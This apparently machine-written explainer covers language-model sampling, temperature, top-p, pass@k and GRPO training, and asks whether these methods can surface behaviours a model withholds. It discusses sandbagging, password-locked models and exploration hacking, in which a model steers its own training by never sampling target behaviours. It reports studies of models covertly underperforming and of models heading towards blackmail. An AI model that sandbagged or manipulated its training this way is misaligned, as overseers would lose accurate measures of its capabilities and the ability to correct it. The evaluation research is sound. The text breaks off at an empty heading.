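# The limits of higher temperature and varied prompts for surfacing suppressed behaviour in language models

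## How language models are sampled and trained, and how a behaviour can be suppressed

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers on different tries, so developers sample many answers to find out what a model can do. Often they also raise the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities so that unlikely tokens come up more often, or they vary the prompt by changing its wording, examples or framing while keeping the task the same. These are forms of elicitation, which means getting a model to show a capability it has. They require few resources because they leave the model unchanged.

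Tests that sample a model's answers can miss behaviours that the model almost never produces. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 answers to a request for some dangerous piece of code and finds no working example. If the model produced one in more than about 0.1% of its answers, a sample of that size would contain none less than 5% of the time. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is lower, but can't tell how much lower. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million would most likely be missing from the developer's 3,000 answers, but would appear about a thousand times in a billion.

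The developer also has to decide whether the run produced none of the code because the model can't write it or because the model is holding back. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report allows for models that recognise a capability test and perform worse during it, which researchers call sandbagging. Whether more samples or a higher temperature can distinguish the two cases depends on how the probabilities arise and how training changes them.

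### From token scores to whole answers

For each possible next token v the model computes a score sᵥ, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. With a temperature T, in the form that Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, the probability of v is

p(v) = exp(sᵥ / T) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ / T)

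where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities come out unchanged. As T approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest score, and as T grows the probabilities drift towards equality. Dividing every score by the same positive number never changes their order, so the favourite token stays the favourite at any temperature. Nor does any token reach a probability of exactly zero, since the exponential of a finite number is always positive, though the value may be so small that nobody will ever see the token drawn.

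Top-p sampling removes the guarantee that every token can be sampled. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because unrestricted sampling from GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, produced incoherent text. They attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are sampled often enough to derail a passage. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales what remains. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1% and p is 0.95, the first two are kept because they add up to 96%. Their probabilities become 93.75% and 6.25%, and the other two tokens are dropped. A behaviour that can only begin with a dropped token will not appear, however many samples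 are taken.

Such settings are common. For example, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sample their mathematics models at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, which makes unlikely tokens rarer than they would be under the model's own probabilities. Testers cannot always choose the temperature. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, mentions reasoning models such as GPT-5 that reject a custom temperature and run at the provider's default.

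A rollout is one complete output. Its probability, given a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and on everything already written:

P(y₁…yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. A rollout of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, has a probability of only about 13%. A behaviour can still be common, because its probability is the sum over all the rollouts that show it, and there may be a vast number of those. For example, a model can solve a problem nearly every time without ever writing the same solution twice. A behaviour is rare when every rollout that shows it depends on unlikely choices. If it requires three choices with a probability of 1% each, its probability is one in a million. Yang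 and colleagues make a similar point about long reasoning, where the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the chain.

A developer with access to the token probabilities can compute this product for a given text in a single pass through the model, without sampling. Jones and colleagues used the method to measure probabilities that would take too much computation to estimate by sampling. But the developer has to write down the text first, and Jones and colleagues concede that the probability of one fixed wording may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions, however they are worded.

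### Counting successes over many samples

The usual measure for repeated sampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A thousand samples give a 63% chance of at least one success if p is one in a thousand, but only 0.1% if p is one in a million. Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) draws 200 programs per task, counts those that pass their tests, and uses that count to calculate the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain at least one that passes.

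The related term "coverage" has two meanings. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), it means the share of problems solved by at least one generated sample. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. Coverage can also mean the share of a single problem's valid solutions that a model finds within a stated number of samples. This measure is stricter, because a model may solve every problem in a set but have only one way of solving each. Both measures depend on the sampling settings as well as the model, because temperature and top-p change p.

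### Training on the model's own rollouts

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt. In most current methods, which are on-policy, the model generates outputs called rollouts, a program or another model scores them with a reward, and the update makes high-scoring rollouts more likely. On-policy training can therefore reward only what the model samples, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model on texts supplied by someone else.

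Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, shows the consequence most plainly. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm, and many reasoning models have since gone through some version of it. For each prompt the model produces a group of rollouts, 64 in the original experiment. Each rollout i receives a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm converts the reward into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / (group standard deviation)

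Every token in the rollout gets this same advantage. Training raises the probabilities of those tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers them if it is negative, while a penalty term keeps the policy from moving too far from a reference model. For example, if two of eight rollouts are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

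If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the rewards give the update no direction. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) says that such prompts "contribute nothing to learning".

A group of rollouts gives a usable training signal only if it contains both right and wrong answers. If each rollout is correct with probability p, a group of N meets this condition with probability 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N, a formula that Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) use in *F-GRPO*. When p is one in a thousand, that is about 0.8% for a group of eight and 6% for a group of 64. When p is one in a million, only about one group of 64 in 16,000 would give a signal. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of samples needed to get both a right and a wrong answer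 to a prompt as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is 3 when p is one half and about 1,000 when p is one in a thousand. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, drops prompts whose rollouts are all right or all wrong and draws others until the batch is full. This keeps each update informative but discards the prompts on which the behaviour has yet to appear.

### Three reasons for a probability near zero

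A behaviour may be missing because the model never learned it. Its training data may have lacked the necessary knowledge, or the task may need more steps than the model can carry out. A rollout may still succeed by chance, but there is no underlying skill to elicit.

A behaviour may also be missing because training narrowed it away. Narrowing is the loss of variety in what a model samples after reinforcement learning, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, with a version they had trained with GRPO on mathematics. On 120 competition problems, training raised the share of correct answers from 10.0% to 19.3%, but it also made the answers more uniform. Across 16 answers to the same problem, the base model gave an average of 15.6 different openings, while the trained model gave 3.2, nearly always some version of "Alright,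 I have this problem". The two models' most likely tokens differed at only about 4% of positions, but these few differences, some of them very early in the text, were enough to change most of what followed.

Plyusov and colleagues explain how GRPO can lower the probability of even correct answers. Suppose half of a model's rollouts on a prompt are correct, and 1% of all its rollouts are correct by an unusual method. By their formula, about 92% of groups of eight will contain both right and wrong answers, and so trigger an update, but will not contain the unusual method. The update raises the probability of the correct rollouts that were sampled. Because probabilities must add up to one, other rollouts lose probability, and these can include correct ones that use the unsampled method. They tested the idea in a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability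 of correct actions rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small share of them. This effect was weaker for very small groups, which seldom triggered an update, and for very large ones, which missed few correct actions. The simulation is far simpler than a language model, and Plyusov and colleagues warn against applying its exact group sizes to real training.

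In deliberate suppression, the model is capable of the behaviour but gives it almost no probability because it aims, or was trained, to withhold it. Researchers build such models to test elicitation methods. Password-locked models, for instance, perform poorly unless the prompt contains a password.

In all three cases, 3,000 blank answers look the same from the outside, but the model may respond differently to further attempts. Narrowing is a by-product of which rollouts earned rewards, and it involves no reaction to being probed. A policy that withholds a behaviour on purpose might recognise a reworded prompt as another test and withhold the behaviour there too. A method that restores lost variety in a narrowed model may therefore fail on a suppressed one, so success on the narrowed model is weak evidence about whether the method works on the suppressed one.

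### Exploration hacking

Researchers call suppression exploration hacking when it happens during reinforcement learning and serves to steer the training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an agent strategically altering its exploration (what it tries) to influence the outcome of training. The formal definition starts with a target set, which contains the policies that the developer hopes training will reach. For each prompt, the target rollouts are those that at least one of these policies would produce with high probability. A policy outside the target set is exploration hacking if it meets two conditions.

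The policy must systematically under-sample target rollouts, meaning that it produces them with extremely low probability on a non-negligible part of the training prompts. Target rollouts then rarely appear during training, so the updates hardly move the policy towards the target. The policy must also have the latent capability to produce target rollouts. Jang and colleagues propose two signs of this capability, either of which suffices. The first, "prompt sensitivity", is that the same policy produces target rollouts with a probability well above zero on another prompt of similar meaning. The second, "parameter proximity", is that a policy with slightly different weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produces them on the original prompts.

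Jang and colleagues are right to be cautious in calling these signs possible heuristics. They don't specify how similar the prompts or the weights must be. A reworded prompt may contain a hint that supplies the missing knowledge, and a large enough change to the weights may teach the skill instead of exposing it. The formal conditions also omit strategy, which is part of the informal definition. A model that ordinary training has narrowed could therefore meet both conditions if it under-samples a solution on one prompt and produces it on a slightly different one. The signs are evidence that a model has a capability, but showing intent requires other evidence, such as written reasoning in which the model plans to underperform.

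Varying the prompt is a way to search for the first of these signs. Raising the temperature tests for neither, since it only rescales the scores and leaves the prompt and weights unchanged. It can help when the behaviour's probability is low, but not too low for the behaviour to appear in the number of samples a developer can draw.

In its complete form, exploration hacking exploits the zero-signal case of GRPO. Every rollout in the group fails, so the reward curve stays flat and the developer concludes that the model cannot learn the task. *A Conceptual Framework for Exploration Hacking*, a post by the same group, hypothesizes that GRPO may be easier to manipulate in this way than PPO, an older algorithm that trains a separate network to predict rewards. Partial forms would be harder to notice. A model might improve a little but stop short of the level that would worry its developers, or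 earn high rewards while trying only solutions that preserve its existing preferences.

In April 2026, Jang and colleagues published an audit of frontier models. The models did not do this spontaneously, but some reasoned about it and underperformed once they had learned enough about their training from prompts or files. In November, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported covert underperformance in a newer OpenAI model. Such underperformance would count as exploration hacking only if it happened during reinforcement learning and served to shape the result.

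## What raising the temperature does to a very unlikely behaviour

Raising the temperature shrinks the gaps between token scores. In the softmax formula all tokens share the same denominator, so it cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities:

p(v) / p(u) = exp((sᵥ − sᵤ) / T)

The logarithm of this ratio, the log-odds of v against u, is (sᵥ − sᵤ) / T, so changing the temperature scales all log-odds by the same factor. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of every ratio, so a token that is a million times less likely than the most likely token at T = 1 is only a thousand times less likely at T = 2.

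Raising the temperature also makes nonsense tokens more likely, often by a larger factor than the unlikely behaviour. When the temperature rises from 1 to T, a token whose logit is g below the favourite's gains a factor of exp(g(1 − 1/T)) relative to the favourite. At T = 1.2, the factor is about 5 for a gap of 10 and 28 for a gap of 20. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove that temperature preserves the order of outcomes and add that the transformation "contains no validity signal". A higher temperature may raise the total probability of good continuations, but it does not distinguish them from bad ones.

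Raising the temperature is only guaranteed to preserve the order of the tokens at a single step. Models apply temperature token by token, so it can change which complete answer is most likely. Suppose an answer begins with A 70% of the time and B 30%, and that A has two equally likely endings while B has one. Each A answer then has a probability of 35%, and the B answer has 30%. At a very high temperature, the first step approaches an even split, so each A answer approaches 25% and the B answer approaches 50%. A higher temperature can therefore favour branches with few continuations, such as stopping early. In a similar example by Skobelev and colleagues, the chance that two samples are identical increases from 16% towards 25% as the temperature rises.

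### A worked example

This example uses made-up numbers. At the start of an answer, the most likely token has a score of 0, the token that begins the withheld behaviour has −10, and 100,000 junk tokens have −20 each. The behaviour then takes 100 further tokens, each with the same risk of being junk as the first, and a single junk token spoils the answer.

At T = 1 the withheld token has a weight of exp(−10), or 0.000045, and the junk tokens have a combined weight of 100,000 × exp(−20), or 0.00021. The favourite has a weight of 1, so the total is very close to 1 and the weights are almost the same as the probabilities. The same calculation at higher temperatures gives:

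| Temperature | Withheld token | Junk, at each step | 100 further tokens without junk | Whole behaviour intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0045% | 0.02% | 98% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1.2 | 0.024% | 0.57% | 56% | 1 in 7,400 |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 14% | 3 in ten million | 1 in 3 billion |
| 2 | 0.12% | 82% | practically nil | practically nil |

Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 1.5 makes the withheld token 24 times more likely, but makes an intact answer more than 100,000 times less likely. The net gain from these two effects peaks at about threefold, near T = 1.2. The withheld token's own probability peaks at about 0.16%, near T = 1.75, and then falls because junk tokens take up too much of the total probability.

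The assumption that one junk token ruins the whole output is strict. If the model could recover from a few stray tokens, or if the behaviour needed only ten more tokens, the chance of seeing the behaviour would peak at a higher temperature. The trade-off would remain, because raising the temperature to make one unlikely step more likely also raises the risk of a junk token at every other step.

Top-p sampling, which many developers use to exclude junk tokens, would also exclude the withheld token. With p set to 0.95, the favourite alone exceeds the threshold at T = 1 (99.97%) and at T = 1.2 (99.4%), so the sampler drops every other token and the behaviour can't occur. The sampler starts to include the withheld token at a temperature of about 1.4. At T = 1.5 it also includes some 64,000 junk tokens, because it takes that many to reach 95%.

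A different cutoff, keeping only the two highest-scoring tokens, would work very well in this example. It would exclude all the junk, and at T = 2 the withheld token would have a probability of 0.67%, about 150 times its probability at T = 1. This works because the example ranks the withheld token above every junk token. Real models don't separate acceptable tokens from junk so cleanly, according to *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried out candidate next tokens one at a time in an unfinished story, let the model finish the text after each, and had a judge model rate the results. With a Qwen3.5 model of 35 billion parameters, acceptable tokens kept turning up deep in the ranking, mixed with unacceptable ones, in a sweep that went to rank 80,000. A cutoff high in the ranking therefore loses many of the acceptable tokens, and moving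 it lower lets in junk.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that these losses compound. If a cutoff rule faces this trade-off at m steps and must still produce mostly valid answers, the share of valid answers it can reach shrinks exponentially with m. They also show that if a model ranks all valid tokens first but its probabilities fall steeply with rank, a temperature low enough to keep nearly all answers valid limits their variety to roughly 1/2ᵐ of what is possible, where m now counts the steps with more than one valid token. Both results concern variety across all valid answers, so a particular withheld token could still sit near the top of the ranking, where a well-placed cutoff would help.

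A similar flood of junk occurs in real models. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, found that top-p sampling at 0.9 let through a median of 2 tokens per step at T = 1 and about 90,000 at T = 2. They also tested coding agents, which work through a long series of commands, on 100 real software issues. With Qwen3.5-9B at T = 1, the agents resolved 33 to 37 issues, depending on the sampler. At T = 2, agents with top-p sampling resolved none, because their commands turned into garbled text within a few turns.

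Some samplers still worked at high temperature. The same agent resolved 51 issues at T = 2 with top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose scores lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score. Temperature shrinks the gaps between scores and their standard deviation by the same factor, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at every temperature, typically just one or two. This protects the agent from junk tokens, but it can't help surface a suppressed behaviour, because any token excluded at T = 1 stays excluded at higher temperatures. Applying a cutoff before temperature has a similar effect, since a higher temperature then only redistributes probability among the tokens that passed. Roush and colleagues note that llama.cpp uses this order by default, while three common inference programs apply temperature first.

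### What a sampling budget can reach

If a behaviour has probability p of appearing in any one rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once in k rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ (the pass@k formula). Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/p rollouts. When k is far below 1/p, the chance is roughly k × p, so doubling the number of rollouts only doubles a very small chance.

Suppose a developer can run 8 million rollouts, for example 64 on each of 125,000 prompts. With the withheld token at −10, as above, the developer can expect about 356 intact examples at T = 1 and about 1,075 at T = 1.2. The higher temperature triples the yield, but the behaviour is already easy to find at T = 1.

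Now put the withheld token at −25, below the junk. Its probability at T = 1 is about 1.4 in 100 billion. A temperature of 1.2 multiplies that by 64, a far larger gain than the token at −10 enjoyed, and still leaves it below one in a billion. To bring the token alone up to one in 8 million takes a temperature of about 1.6, at which more than a quarter of all tokens are junk. A third case, with the token at −16, starts close to one in 8 million. The table gives the chance that 8 million rollouts contain at least one intact example:

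| Score of the withheld token | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | almost certain | almost certain | 0.27% |
| −16 | 59% | 99.9% | 0.005% |
| −25 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.00001% |

Raising the temperature makes much difference only in the middle row, where the probability is already near one over the budget. At −25, even the best temperature, about 1.26, gives a chance of only one in 190. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, a run without any success gets no signal towards the behaviour, so a modest rise in temperature can determine whether a run gets any. But this applies only to behaviours whose probability is within a few powers of ten of one over the budget.

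The earlier limit of about 0.1% after 3,000 answers without a success comes from the same arithmetic. If the true probability is p, then n rollouts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n failures and no success, 3/n is an upper bound on p with 95% confidence. For 8 million failures, the bound is about one in 2.7 million. The bound assumes that the rollouts are independent, that the test recognises every success, and that the policy stays the same throughout. The last assumption does not hold during training.

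Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when an output's probability is much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of samples, the observed rate is nearly always zero. Sampling therefore gives almost no information about whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

The bound also holds only for the sampling settings used in the test. In the worked example with the token at −10, a developer who samples 8 million rollouts at T = 1.5 has a 99.7% chance of seeing no intact example. The developer would conclude that the behaviour's probability is below one in 2.7 million. This is correct at T = 1.5, but at the model's ordinary temperature the behaviour appears once in 22,000 rollouts. A test at high temperature can make a model look safer, or less capable, than it is.

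Estimating the probability of a rare output more accurately requires a search aimed at that output. Wu and Hilton tested this on small language models with one to four layers. The models always chose their highest-scoring token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities of rare outputs with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536. One method, importance sampling, draws inputs that make the target output more likely and then corrects for the bias. It clearly beat random sampling on outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Raising the temperature also changes the distribution a developer samples from, but it doesn't target any particular output. The targeted methods need the target token to be specified in advance, but a developer looking for an unknown behaviour doesn't know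 which token to target.

### Behaviours that need more than one unlikely token

The examples so far require only one unlikely token, after which the model continues easily. If a behaviour requires several unlikely choices, their log-odds gaps add up, so three choices at −10 are about as unlikely as a single choice at −30. With 8 million rollouts, the chance of seeing all three in one intact answer is about one in 1.4 million at T = 1 and one in 16,000 at T = 1.2. The higher temperature makes the behaviour more than eighty times as likely to appear, but the rollouts would still almost certainly miss it.

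A model might also produce the unlikely token and then return to its usual behaviour. A program that begins as a serious attempt can still end in a deliberate mistake, and a model that has started to comply can refuse in the next sentence. If the model completes the behaviour in only one of every thousand such starts, the expected number of examples at T = 1 falls from 356 to 0.36.

There is some evidence that reasoning models return to their original plan after being diverted. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took reasoning in which models were heading towards blackmail in a fictional scenario, and inserted sentences meant to discourage it. Sentences written by hand or by other models barely changed how often the models ended up blackmailing someone. Sentences that the same model had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases preventing the blackmail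 altogether. Yet both kinds usually changed the plan in the text right around them, the handwritten ones in 65% of cases and the model's own in 67%, so the models apparently often took up the foreign idea and then dropped it. When the researchers instead deleted a planning sentence, the models tended to write something similar later on.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open reasoning models on problems that all nine could solve. They cut off a model's correct reasoning at one of five points, damaged the latest step with random characters, false facts or unrelated text, and let the model continue eight times. The models mostly still reached the right answer, helped by expressions of doubt such as "wait". Larger models recovered better, and early damage did more harm than late damage. In a capability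 test this ability to recover is welcome, because it softens the damage from stray junk tokens. For a developer who hopes that a random slip will set off a withheld behaviour, the same ability works against the plan.

However, models don't always recover. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes a test that places an unhelpful thought at the very start of a model's reasoning and lets the model continue. von Recum and colleagues report that models struggle after such a misleading start. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at competition mathematics, cut each at ten points, and sampled 16 continuations from every cut. The model often still found the right answer from early cuts, but in the examples shown its success rate dropped sharply at some point and stayed low.

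A model may therefore recover from a slip or continue from it, depending on where the slip occurs and how well it fits the surrounding text. All of these experiments used sentences, whole steps or the model's own failed reasoning. None forced a single unlikely token or involved a skill that a model had learned to withhold. A model that withholds a behaviour on purpose would plausibly return to withholding it after a random slip, but this is an inference. Such a model has a reason to give the behaviour a low probability at every step, whereas a model narrowed by training may have lost only the habit of starting an answer in a certain way.

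If the difficulty lies in a single early choice, changing only that choice is more efficient than adding noise everywhere. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) compared these approaches in two small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B, after supervised fine-tuning. Perturbing only the beginning of the answer generally gave a higher pass@k than a temperature of 1.3 or 1.6, most clearly with 8 to 32 samples, and largely preserved accuracy on a single try. With 64 samples, the higher temperatures sometimes caught up. The general advantage of perturbing only the beginning is consistent with the worked example, since it adds no noise to the later tokens.

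### Why coverage rises, peaks and falls

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, treat the problem more generally. They compare a model with a target distribution, which contains the texts that the model ought to produce. Precision is the share of the model's output that is plausible under the target. Recall is the share of the target that the model's output covers, and so resembles coverage in the sense of the share of valid solutions reached. In their graded version of both measures, a positive number λ sets the emphasis, and low values of λ pick out texts that the model produces too rarely. Their theorem states that, at temperature T,

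recall ≤ (1/λ) × (A / Vᴸ) × exp(ZL / T)

Here L is the length of the text in tokens, V is the size of the vocabulary, A is the number of acceptable texts of that length, and Z is the largest gap between any two token scores. The bound for precision is the same without the factor 1/λ. As T grows, the exponential approaches 1 and the precision bound falls towards A / Vᴸ, the share of all possible token sequences that are acceptable, which is practically zero for any text of reasonable length.

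The theorem needs hardly any assumptions about the model or the target, but it is informative only at high temperatures. In the worked example, with two acceptable tokens out of 100,002 and a largest gap of 20, the bound on single-step precision is above 1 until T reaches about 1.85, so it rules nothing out below that temperature. At T = 2 the bound is 0.44 for a single step and 0.44¹⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻³⁵, over 100 steps.

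Verine and colleagues add a proposition about a simplified case to explain why recall first rises, which an upper bound can't do. At every step, the target spreads its probability evenly over K acceptable tokens, and the model matches it everywhere except at two positions. At the first, the model gives some acceptable tokens too much probability and others too little. At the second, it gives a small probability ε to unacceptable tokens. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities at the first position, which helps recall, but makes unacceptable tokens more likely at the second, which hurts it. Recall for texts that use the underweighted tokens depends on the product of these two effects. If ε is below a certain threshold, recall rises to a peak at some temperature and then declines.

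One setting they plot has a vocabulary of 100 tokens, of which 10 are acceptable, a leak of 5%, and a mild preference for half of the acceptable tokens. By their formulas, going from T = 1 to T = 2 raises the neglected half's share of the acceptable probability from 47.5% to 48.7%, but lowers the total probability of acceptable tokens at the leaky position from 95% to 59%. The two halves were already nearly balanced at T = 1, so the loss of acceptable probability soon outweighs the gain in balance.

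The proposition fits mild neglect better than deep suppression. The threshold for the leak is close to 1 when only a tiny fraction of the vocabulary is acceptable, but it drops as the neglect gets more severe. The further result, that recall ends up lower than at T = 1, roughly requires the neglected tokens to hold a larger share of the probability than the acceptable tokens hold of the vocabulary. A deliberately suppressed behaviour may not meet that condition. The token at −25 in the worked example has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ at T = 1, so drawing tokens completely at random would produce it more often, at one in 100,000. High temperature fails in that case because junk accumulates over the rest of the answer. The proposition leaves this out, since it has only one leaky position.

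The tests by Verine and colleagues broadly agree with the theory. They trained a model to write multiplication problems with some digits underrepresented in the training data. As the temperature increased, the model's recall rose, then declined and eventually reached zero. On CodeContests, a set of 165 hard programming problems, and on a story-writing task, recall improved little or not at all before it fell. To check that acceptable tokens are scarce, they measured what share of the vocabulary a strong model needs to cover 90% of its probability on CodeContests. The share was about 0.03%, but it was 8% when they raised the threshold to 99%, so the estimate depends heavily on the threshold.

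Their measure of recall in programming, pass@100 minus pass@1, can also mislead, since it can rise only because pass@1 falls. On MathQA-Python, a set of easier programming tasks, an Olmo model with one billion parameters had a pass@1 of 42% and a recall of 37% at T = 1. At T = 1.6, recall was 47%, the highest they report for ordinary training, but pass@1 had fallen to 20%. Adding the two figures gives a pass@100 of about 79% at T = 1 and 67% at T = 1.6, so the model solved fewer problems within 100 tries even though its measured recall rose.

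Other studies find the peak at very different temperatures. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) tried 12 temperatures between 0.6 and 3.0 on HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks. The base model's pass@100 rose to 91% at T = 2.6, then fell. At every temperature, its correct programs still resembled one another more than those of a model fine-tuned for variety. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compared 13 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy, while the other seven lost at most 10.

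A moderate increase in temperature often does help to surface behaviours that a model produces fairly readily. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) counted how many distinct, checked outcomes a model reached within a fixed number of samples. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 increased this coverage in 38 of 40 comparisons, although the quality of a single answer dropped in 25 of them. A developer can find the best setting for such a task by trying several temperatures and counting successes. But a suppressed behaviour may not appear at any temperature, so the developer can't tell whether a given setting is too low or too high.

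## Repeated-sampling studies of models before and after reinforcement learning

The most direct way to measure narrowing is to draw many answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning and compare which problems each version solves at least once. Several research groups have done this in mathematics, programming and puzzles, where a program can check the answers. Most found that the model loses some solutions in training, but some found lasting gains. All of them rely on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, which gets harder to interpret as k grows.

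### How to estimate pass@k, and how two curves can cross

Suppose a tester draws n answers to a problem and c of them are correct. The standard estimate, for any k up to n, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all selections of k answers that contain no correct one. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 possible selections, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives only 67%. This shortcut is too low on average, because an underestimate of p lowers the result by more than an equally large overestimate raises it. The selection formula has no such bias, since every selection of k answers is itself a fair sample of k answers.

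When k equals n, the only possible selection is the full set of samples, so each problem scores either 0 or 1. One correct answer in a thousand then counts as much as a thousand correct answers. The largest k on a pass@k curve is often equal to n.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. On a single problem, the model with the higher success rate has the higher pass@k at every k, so two curves can cross only if training helps on some problems and hurts on others. For example, a base model (one that has not yet gone through reinforcement learning) might solve each problem in a two-problem benchmark 10% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 90% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. With one sample, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 10%. The base model moves ahead at seven samples, and at 50 it scores 99.5% against 52%. The trained model's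 score is still only 61% at 256 samples but reaches about 98% at 3,000, so someone who stopped testing at 256 could wrongly conclude that it cannot solve the second problem.

### Losses that appear only at large k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, and the later studies respond to this comparison. For mathematics, they paired Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a version that other researchers had trained with GRPO. They drew 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the smallest ones, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They tested other pairs of models on programming and on questions about images.

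The trained models scored higher with one or a few samples, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of samples and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of 272 technical questions, the largest base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the questions within 128 samples than its trained counterpart. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, while the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

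Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. To see how the loss develops, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems, with eight rollouts per prompt, and tested it at intervals:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
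|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. On held-out problems it rose only 3.2 points, while pass@256 fell 4.4 points. The extra training therefore mostly made the model more reliable on problems it had already practised. The first 150 steps did little harm by comparison. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, pass@256 was a point higher at step 150 than before training. Three of the six algorithms tested also matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the held-out problems.

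Training with 32 rollouts per prompt instead of eight improved pass@k slightly at large k, but the base model still scored higher. The run with 32 rollouts stopped after 220 steps, before the model had converged. Since pass@256 falls as training continues, some of that run's advantage over the eight-rollout run may come from less training. A penalty for moving away from the original model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

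Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature to match the base model's higher average entropy (the randomness of its token choices). On AMC23, another set of competition problems, this took a temperature of 0.9. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss. The higher temperature did not restore the base model's distribution, because training had also changed which tokens the model preferred.

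### Counting solutions kept, lost and gained

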